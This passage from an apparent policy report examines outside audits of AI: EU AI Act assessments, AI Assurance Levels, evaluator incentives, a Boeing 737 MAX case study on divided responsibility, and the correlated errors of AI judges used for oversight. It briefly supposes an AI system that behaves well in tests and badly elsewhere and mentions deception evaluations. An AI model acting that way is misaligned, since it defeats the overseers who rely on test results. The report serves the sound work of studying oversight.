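| The most capable general-purpose models | The provider, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

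A system's risk category depends on what it is for, so an agent does not become high-risk merely because it acts for days without approval. A program that ranks job applicants is usually high-risk even if it does nothing else, but no outside body has to check it before sale. The provider must keep technical documents that authorities can inspect later. This saves money, but it leaves the company selling the product to judge it, and authorities may look closely only after somebody complains.

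A notified body examines a biometric system's technical documents and the provider's procedures for managing quality. It can see training and test data and demand further tests. If it still cannot reach a conclusion, it can ask for access to the trained model. Where the Act requires a certificate, the provider cannot legally sell the system without one, and the notified body can later suspend or withdraw it. This gives the notified body more power to stop a product than METR has at Anthropic.

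The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and bans them from consulting for those providers. Notified bodies must have permanent access to technical, legal and scientific staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI. They may subcontract work, but must know enough to evaluate the results. This rule gives them the job of evaluating other assessors' work, which no one had at OpenAI, where four evaluators answered separate questions.

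However, providers can usually choose their notified body and pay its fees, so a strict one may lose business. The Act avoids this problem for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities by having a public authority carry out any outside assessment they need.

A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. If an agent is allowed to send decisions it previously only drafted, the provider must decide whether the change is substantial. A provider that assessed its own system the first time also makes this decision, and has an incentive to call the change minor because that avoids a new assessment.

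### What an alert from the scientific panel can trigger

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers should also use outside evaluators unless they search for qualified ones and cannot find any. The shortage of evaluators can therefore weaken this safeguard.

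A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model is among the most capable but its developer has not treated it as such. The panel must explain its reasons and describe the facts.

After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation, and can ask for access to the model or its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

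The panel cannot order any of these steps, and the Commission does not have to take them. But an alert is harder to ignore than the advice of Axon's board was, because the Commission has to inform a board of representatives from the member states before it uses these powers. Panel members do not work inside AI companies, so they may learn of a danger only after release. They can ask the Commission to demand information for them, but only if they already know enough to justify the request.

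### Two people must confirm a biometric match

The AI Act also sets a rule for high-risk systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The system's user may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it. A stadium that used face recognition to find banned fans would have to meet this condition before it turned anyone away. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone.

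The Act's preamble allows both people to work for the same organisation, and one may operate the system. Automatic logs can be enough to prove that each made a separate check. But a log can record two clicks without showing whether the second person looked at the face before agreeing. The user could reduce this problem by hiding each person's answer from the other until both have decided.

Police, border, immigration and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, and their mistakes can lead to arrests. The rule will take effect in December 2027 with the other requirements for listed high-risk uses, so there is no record yet of how often the two checkers disagree.

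### The AI Assurance Levels

A notified body's certificate and a review by METR are both outside assessments, but they justify different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish. The levels are for companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | What auditors can conclude | What they need | Position in January 2026 |
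|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if the company's information is accurate | Limited access to non-public information | Best existing practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks more broadly | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Deeper access to systems and organisational processes | Not yet feasible |
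| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Ways to verify the evidence without trusting the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company gives its auditors what it says are the records of all its large training runs. The auditors can check whether the records are consistent with each other, but a run the company left out would not appear in them. To rule out such a run, auditors would need evidence from another source, such as a reliable measure of how much computing power the company had used. Even excellent analysis of a company's documents therefore cannot reach AAL-4.

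METR's access at Anthropic, which began nine months after the proposal, appears to be a step towards AAL-2 because its staff can look across the company. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is harder to classify, because Apollo sees a lot of non-public material, but only about part of one model's training. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part as a finding about the whole, and recommend auditing the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together.

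Such an audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The team would need experts in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues wrote guidelines that add privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They also advise auditors to study the incentives inside AI companies, since a good test is of little use if managers reward staff for ignoring it.

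Few organisations employ people with all these skills, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. A consortium could combine Apollo's knowledge of deception with SecureBio's knowledge of biology. It would need a lead auditor with the authority to ask for more work when the members' findings did not fit together.

Many of the co-authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but their employers would gain work if governments adopted it.

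### Who could do the work

Freedman estimates that only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI, and Apollo's six-person pilot at OpenAI will take two person-years. At that rate, examining one similar question each year for each of the four kinds of risk at five companies would take 40 person-years annually. The existing organisations might manage this if they did little else. A full audit would involve many more questions, and laws such as Illinois's could require one every year.

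Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most evaluators. But Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR has raised. If companies fund most of the growth in evaluation, they will influence which organisations and methods grow.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluators with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds paid for their own ratings and could look for the agency that gave the best one. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

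California's expert group recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. A company could still pay its evaluator, but it could no longer choose one it expected to be lenient. Letting the company choose from a pool of evaluators would achieve less, because an evaluator who wants more work would still have to please the company.

Evaluators can feel pressure from AI companies even when the companies don't pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, which doesn't charge the companies it evaluates, told California legislators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Having the state assign evaluators would help here too, if the law also gave them a right of access that the company could not withdraw after a critical report.

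The expert group also proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Academics and small evaluators could benefit if allowed to use it for their research. But while audits remain voluntary, a surcharge gives companies another reason to avoid them.

### The case against mandatory audits

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813. It argued that methods for auditing AI vary with the system and its use, and that the state risked favouring some methods before anyone knew which worked best. It said legislators should first decide which uses need an outside check. It also objected that an organisation could win the state's approval without a record of successful audits or independent proof that its methods work. The association's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which such laws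 might affect, but also EY, an accounting firm that could sell audits.

The criticism of auditors' qualifications is well founded, because the enacted law leaves the hard decisions to the agency. But the immaturity of tests matters more for some kinds of audit than for others. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether a manager overruled a warning, even if experts disagree about the best test for deception. Such disagreement is a much stronger objection to certifying that a model is safe, or to the legal presumption that California dropped.

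In another reply, made in 2024, Anthropic argued that governments, companies and researchers would learn what to test by trying out a system of outside testing (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, 2026). They can learn this from a trial only if the results reach other evaluators. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results, so that others can judge the quality of their work.

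Another objection is cost. In its analysis of AB 1405, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted the alliance's 2025 warning that audits were expensive. The alliance prefers that companies manage risks and assess the impact of their own systems, which is cheaper but again leaves each company to judge itself. A law could limit the cost by requiring outside audits only for companies that build the most powerful models and letting smaller companies use internal checks. This would spare small companies the expense but miss a less powerful model that a hospital or employer used for important decisions.

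The alliance also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice, because courts may consider whether a company was audited. It asked legislators to state that lacking an audit could not by itself prove negligence. SB 813 rules out liability based solely on failing to meet one of its standards, but it does not address companies that were never audited. Lawyers may therefore advise clients to get an audit.

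Audits can also give people more confidence than the evidence supports. From 2029, registered auditors in California must show their state registration number in their advertising. A customer may take the number as a sign of quality and never see the notice on the agency's website that the state does not endorse the auditors.

O'Shaughnessy warns that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which may make it harder for evaluators to persuade them to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that a company runs mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both problems are plausible. If a law required only a signed report, many companies would probably treat it as a formality. That would be harder to do if the law let auditors choose their own questions and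 sent their full findings to a regulator.

By June 2026, Anthropic had moved from urging experiments with outside testing to supporting compulsory tests. Amodei wrote that qualified third parties should test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government should block models that fail to meet high safety standards. He cited the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, as an example to follow, although it has delegated much of its checking to manufacturers' employees.

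## Who answers when an assessment was divided: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei cited as an example for AI, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the new aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings and software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing and the FAA had divided the checking of that software among many people. Several of the people who had to approve it did not know how powerful it had become, and no court has convicted any of them.

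Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. The FAA commissioned the first, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which produced *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Its 28 specialists came from the FAA, nine other aviation authorities and NASA, and worked under an independent chair. None of those from the FAA had worked on certifying the MAX. The second was by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Their report is more critical of Boeing and the FAA, but the two investigations agree on the main facts about the software.

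### What the software did

Boeing gave the MAX larger, more efficient engines to compete with a new Airbus. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the engines' size and position led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. In some conditions, the nose of the MAX tended to rise too easily. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without a command from the pilots.

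MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Each sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A high angle can mean that the wing is about to lose lift, or stall. If the sensor in use wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could raise the nose again, but MCAS could then push it back down.

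### How Boeing and the FAA divided the checks

Aviation authorities around the world let manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on their behalf. At Boeing, the unit that did this for the FAA had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that delegation need not reduce safety if the regulator stays closely involved. On the MAX, the FAA first delegated approval of about 40% of the plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. It later delegated more, including safety documents on MCAS.

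The FAA also divided the work among its own staff. Certification engineers examined the design, while the Aircraft Evaluation Group considered how airlines would use the aircraft and what training pilots needed. The FAA worried that many small differences from the previous 737 might together require more training. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require anyone to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

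MCAS attracted little attention partly because of how Boeing presented it. The House Committee found that in 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe it as part of an existing function, to avoid extra costs, certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing then spread the description of MCAS across updates to several documents about the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew of MCAS, but that its implications were hard to recognise because details reached "disconnected groups" in fragments.

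### One change and who knew about it

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. During flight tests, it found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. Because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, it has to move further. The Seattle Times article *Flawed Analysis, Failed Oversight* (Gates, 2019) reported that the limit on one movement rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

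The change made pilots' reaction times much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would reach the old limit in about two seconds and the new one in about nine. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, when the stabiliser would have moved just over one degree. The old limit capped a single activation at 0.6 degrees however slowly the pilot responded, but under the new one a pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees, more than twice what Boeing had assumed.

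The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Test pilots know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the guidance, and a NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer times even for events they expected. According to the House Committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator session and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.

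Boeing's safety analysis covered version C of the software requirements, which had only the high-speed settings. Version D added the low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the aircraft with version E. Boeing did not update the analysis because its engineers considered high speed the critical case. They also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the pilot would correct the aircraft after each. Another analysis covered only the worst combination of sensor faults, with one sensor lost and the other wrong. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore did not cover a fault in a single sensor, which occurred in both crashes.

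On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved the redesign. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The table shows who knew what about MCAS and its redesign.

| Person or group | What they knew and did |
|---|---|
| Boeing engineers working on MCAS | Knew of the low-speed change but did not update the safety analysis |
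| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor and could act repeatedly |
| A Boeing employee representing the FAA | Raised concerns inside Boeing about false readings and repeated activation, but did not tell the FAA |
| Forkner | Requested the change to the manual; according to prosecutors, learned of the low-speed change about eight months later |
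| FAA certification engineers | Some may have had briefings on MCAS, but the certification plans did not describe the low-speed change |
| FAA specialists in pilot training | Did not fully understand MCAS and could not properly judge what training it required |
| Airline pilots | Mostly did not know that MCAS existed |

The training specialists could not have asked for the missing information, because they had no way of knowing that anything was missing. Boeing already had the facts needed to find the danger. With hindsight, the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, the FAA would probably have demanded a special analysis. It thought this analysis would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

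### What followed the 346 deaths

In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading the Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. They agreed not to pursue the case if Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion and followed anti-fraud rules for three years. Most of the money went to airlines, and $500 million to a fund for the victims' families.

Forkner is the only person prosecutors have charged over the MAX. They relied on messages from November 2016 in which he told a colleague he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Later that year, Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors about the MAX,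 without admitting or denying the claim.

The case against Boeing reopened in 2024, when the Justice Department decided that the company had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Boeing instead agreed to pay another $444.5 million to the families and a $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on safety and compliance, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he had no authority to refuse, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

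An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and in May declined to rehear the families' case, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* describes the criminal case as over.

Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment. But Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the crash in Ethiopia, felt there could be no meaningful accountability without a trial, according to Yamat in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive a criminal case*.

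Families have also sued for compensation. In August 2026, a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died in the Ethiopia crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). That month, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the same crash, heard Boeing accept full responsibility in open court for the first time (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated*). But because Boeing accepted liability, the jury did not have to examine who in the company had made which decision.

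Congress changed the certification rules in December 2020, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the employees a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and the manufacturer may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical features. Concerns about pressure on these employees remain. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence.

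### Why blame is hard to assign

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He criticised two common ways of dealing with it. One holds the person at the top responsible, even if that person had little to do with the decision. The other blames the whole group, which lets careless members avoid individual blame. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they could fairly plead ignorance or pressure.

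Boeing's settlements are closer to blaming the whole group, because the company pays. Applying Thompson's test would require finding out who decided to leave the safety analysis at version C and whether that person had reason to doubt the decision. Nadia Milleron, whose daughter Samya Stumo died in Ethiopia, said after a jury awarded her family nearly $50 million that Boeing's acceptance of liability had kept the families from learning who was responsible. Her interview with Democracy Now appears in French in Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*.

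Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Besides many hands, she identified three obstacles to accountability: people treat software faults as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products without accepting liability for them. She also distinguished liability, which concerns compensating victims, from accountability, which concerns who must answer for the harm. Boeing has accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, but the public still has no full account of who was responsible for each decision.

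Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect its passengers. The nearest operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

After the MAX crashes, some people questioned the foreign pilots' competence. The House Committee noted that the captain of the Indonesian flight had more than 5,100 hours of experience on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200. The day before the crash, MCAS had pushed down the nose of the same aircraft with a different crew. A third pilot who was in the cockpit told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. That flight's captain reported the warning messages but not that they had cut the power. The next crew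 therefore lacked information that could have helped them, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before they crashed. The captain's omission mattered, but Boeing had left MCAS out of his manual, and he was trying to describe its failure without that information.

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes that everyone whose actions contributed to a harmful result should, by default, bear full responsibility for it, even if they did not intend or foresee it. He wants to avoid searching for a culprit and to give everyone in the network a reason to improve it. The FAA's training specialists would then share responsibility with the people who had not told them about the redesign, which might lead the specialists to ask more questions next time. But punishing both groups equally would be unfair, because withholding the information was worse than not having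 received it.

### Testing three remedies

One remedy is to have a named person sign for the whole assessment, much as some hospitals name a clinical owner for each AI tool. But a signature alone is not enough. On the MAX, Boeing's chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing about two of its most dangerous features. The signatory should also have to confirm specific facts, such as which sensors a system uses, what happens if each one fails and which version the safety analysis covers. For the MAX, the signatory would have had to record that the analysis covered version C while the aircraft used version E, a mismatch that someone with no engineering knowledge could notice.

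American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports personally since 2002, which gives them a reason to demand reliable information from their staff. A signatory for an AI system would need similar authority to demand information, time to investigate and the right to refuse to sign. Without these, the signatory would be another of Elish's crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

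Another remedy is a duty to report changes to every reviewer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers list every proposed change, however trivial, and describe changes in function as early as possible. It also recommended that the FAA's training specialists learn of all differences between related aircraft, even those that engineers consider unimportant for safety. Reporting those differences is essential because Boeing's engineers had decided that the low-speed change did not require a new safety analysis.

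A duty to report changes fits the MAX case best. A short notice that MCAS now worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser about four times as far would have given the training specialists a reason to reconsider the manual. However, 24 engineers could not carefully read every change to every Boeing aircraft. Reviewers would need a summary of what each change does, and they should have to reply whether it affects their conclusions. A notice still might not have corrected the assumption about a four-second response, because that came from the FAA's own guidance.

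Under joint liability, victims can claim their full compensation from any of the parties responsible, who then settle the shares among themselves. Each reviewer would have a financial reason to check that the others had done their work. But this would have been hard to apply to the MAX, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that people cannot sue the government over how the FAA chooses to check aircraft designs. Milleron might still not have learned who made the decisions, since one party could accept liability and pay, as Boeing did.

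Joint liability could also drive away AI evaluators. METR's $71 million in commitments is less than 3% of what Boeing agreed to pay in 2021. An evaluator of that size might refuse to examine dangerous systems, or might write reports too vague to be wrong. It would be fairer to make evaluators liable for hiding what they know or claiming to have run tests they did not, and to leave most of the financial risk with the developer.

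### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites the MAX crashes as a reminder that safety work is never finished, even in an industry with an excellent record. It proposes an internal audit, partly modelled on aviation, in which an AI company documents each stage of development so that auditors can trace how it made its decisions. Such records would help to answer Thompson's question about who contributed what. But Boeing also had plenty of documents, so somebody has to read the records together.

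The Boeing case is a good comparison for how organisations divide an assessment. OpenAI's four evaluators answer separate questions, and nobody is clearly responsible for combining the answers. Like Boeing, an AI developer may decide which changes are important enough to mention to outsiders. Organisations also often rely on a person to notice an agent's mistake and stop it in time. They should test whether ordinary staff can do this on a normal working day, because people who know that a fault is coming will react faster.

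The comparison is weaker for the technology itself. MCAS followed written requirements, so an engineer could look up how fast and how far it would move the stabiliser and work out its response to a false reading. A trained AI model has no equivalent specification. After retraining a model, a developer can tell evaluators which data and rewards it used, but cannot list everything the model will now do differently. A duty to report changes to an AI model would therefore have to include repeating the relevant tests. A signatory could confirm which version the evaluators had tested, but not that they had found every dangerous behaviour.

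AI also involves more contributors. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Moss and colleagues including Nissenbaum, revisits her four obstacles. It points out that developers often build on data and models made by others, and that errors are easier to excuse when people expect a statistical system to be wrong some of the time. If a hospital's AI agent harms a patient, the hospital may have to trace the fault through an application builder and a model developer to a dataset whose creators never knew of the hospital.

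AI models also change much more often than aircraft do. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in June 2012 and received it almost five years later, but its safety analysis ended up two versions behind. The faster pace of AI updates strengthens the case for Brundage and colleagues' proposal that a finding lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

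## When several reviewers do better than one

Many people checked the Boeing 737 MAX and still missed the danger, so adding reviewers does not guarantee a better assessment. How much extra reviewers help depends on whether they make different mistakes, and on what happens when only one of them objects. The worked examples below use invented probabilities. The measurements that follow come from research on AI models, scientific conferences, ethics committees and cancer care.

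### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that, under certain conditions, a larger group deciding by majority vote is more likely to be right, and a very large one is almost certain to be. Exactly one of two answers must be correct, each member must be more likely to be right than wrong, and the members must vote independently, so that one member's mistake does not make another's more likely.

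Suppose five reviewers have to say whether an AI system is safe, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

The total is 83.7%, and for 25 such reviewers it would be about 98%. But if each of the five were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time, which is worse than any one member.

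Dietrich (2008) argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies assuming both competence and independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between the two. The difficulty is that some cases mislead most reviewers. Suppose each reviewer is right 85% of the time on four cases out of five, but only 10% of the time on the fifth, because the system behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. Each reviewer is right 70% of the time on average. A majority of five is right in 78% of cases, but even a huge panel cannot do better than 80%, because it gets nearly all the misleading cases wrong.

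### Why a majority vote is wrong for specialists

The theorem also assumes that every reviewer can judge the whole question, but neither a pharmacist nor a security engineer can do that for an agent that renews prescriptions. Suppose instead that an assessment covers five fields, and that a faulty system has one fault, equally likely to be in any of them. A specialist finds a fault in her own field 80% of the time. If her field contains no fault, she objects 10% of the time, whether or not another field has one. The reviewers make their mistakes independently.

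A panel might have five specialists from the same field and a rule that any objection counts. If the fault is in their field, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. If it is in one of the other four fields, they can object only by luck, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41.0%. On average, the panel catches 0.2 × 99.97% + 0.8 × 41.0% = 52.8% of faults.

A panel with one specialist from each field misses a fault only if the relevant specialist misses it and the other four raise no objection. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or 13.1%, so the mixed panel catches 86.9% of faults. Its real advantage is larger, because the catch rates for both panels include objections made by chance. Without those, the single-field panel would catch about 20% of faults and the mixed panel 80%.

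A majority vote would remove this advantage. Three reviewers must object to reject a system, but only one member of the mixed panel understands the fault. If she objects, there is a 5.23% chance that at least two of the other four also object by luck. If she misses the fault, there is a 0.37% chance that at least three of them do. The panel catches only 0.8 × 5.23% + 0.2 × 0.37% = 4.3% of faults. Five specialists from one field would catch 19.5% by majority vote, because several of them can recognise the same fault.

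### What to do with a single objection

Letting any objection block a system creates the opposite problem. Each of the five reviewers objects to 10% of sound systems, so the panel blocks 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of them. If 20 of every 100 systems are faulty, the panel would block about 17 of the faulty ones and 33 of the 80 sound ones. Two thirds of its rejections would be mistaken, which would soon give managers good reason to ignore it.

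A better rule is that an objection triggers a joint examination. The objector explains the concern, the specialist in the relevant field examines it, and the whole panel considers the evidence before deciding. In the table, a joint examination is assumed to be right 90% of the time.

| Rule for the mixed panel | Faulty systems blocked | Sound systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection blocks | 86.9% | 41.0% |
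| Two objections block | 28.6% | 8.1% |
| A majority blocks | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| Any objection triggers a joint examination | 78.2% | 4.1% |

The figures in the last row are 90% of 86.9% and 10% of 41.0%. Requiring two objections misses most of the faults because the second objection usually has to come from a reviewer who doesn't understand the problem.

Joint examination takes time. In the example with 20 faulty systems in 100, the panel would have to examine about half of all systems together. It could save time by having the relevant specialist first answer each objection in writing, and meeting only if the objector was not satisfied.

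The assumed 90% is also optimistic if members defer to whoever is most senior or confident. The panel can reduce this risk by recording each member's view before the discussion and requiring a written reason for dismissing an objection. The calculation also assumes that each fault belongs to one field, but some dangers arise only from a combination, such as a security measure that depends on a nurse reading hundreds of confirmations. The panel should therefore discuss how the specialists' findings fit together even if nobody objects.

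### Mistakes that reviewers make together

An organisation may ask several people from one field to look for the same faults, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose five security engineers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all five miss about one fault in 3,000 (0.2⁵).

Now suppose that a tenth of each engineer's misses are common-cause errors, which all five make together because they share data, training or assumptions. Each engineer misses 20% of faults, so all five miss the same 2%. Independent misses add only about 0.02%. The panel now misses about one fault in 50, more than sixty times as many as if all misses were independent, although each engineer's miss rate is unchanged. Hiring five more engineers who make the same common-cause errors would hardly help, because they would miss the same 2%.

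Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds was an error of this kind, because an FAA engineer who checked it against the FAA's own guidance would have found nothing wrong.

The same problem affects the EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm the same match 1% of the time. If half of their mistakes are shared, because some people in the database look very similar to the person in the picture, the figure is about 5%. Giving the second person a different photograph might solve this, but hiding the first person's answer from them would not.

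### How often AI judges make the same mistake

Developers often use language models to mark other models' answers or choose the better of two. Using several models may not provide independent opinions, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

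A judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues compared nine judges' marks for 39 models. Even after accounting for each model's accuracy, they found that judges favoured models whose answers resembled their own.

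Researchers often express the effect of shared errors as an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges, the formula is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors are unrelated to another's, and 1 means the judges err on exactly the same items. If r stays the same as the panel grows, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r.

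In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

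Newer models may be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured shared errors among 21 judge configurations, some from the same model family, as they checked product labels for online shops.

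| Source | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

These numbers measure how much information the votes contain, not how accurate a panel will be. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than any of its members. The best of Kohli's judges roughly matched their panel on one set of questions and beat it on others. But finding the best judge requires an answer key, which assessors of a new system usually don't have. Without one, a panel at least protects them from relying on a single poor judge.

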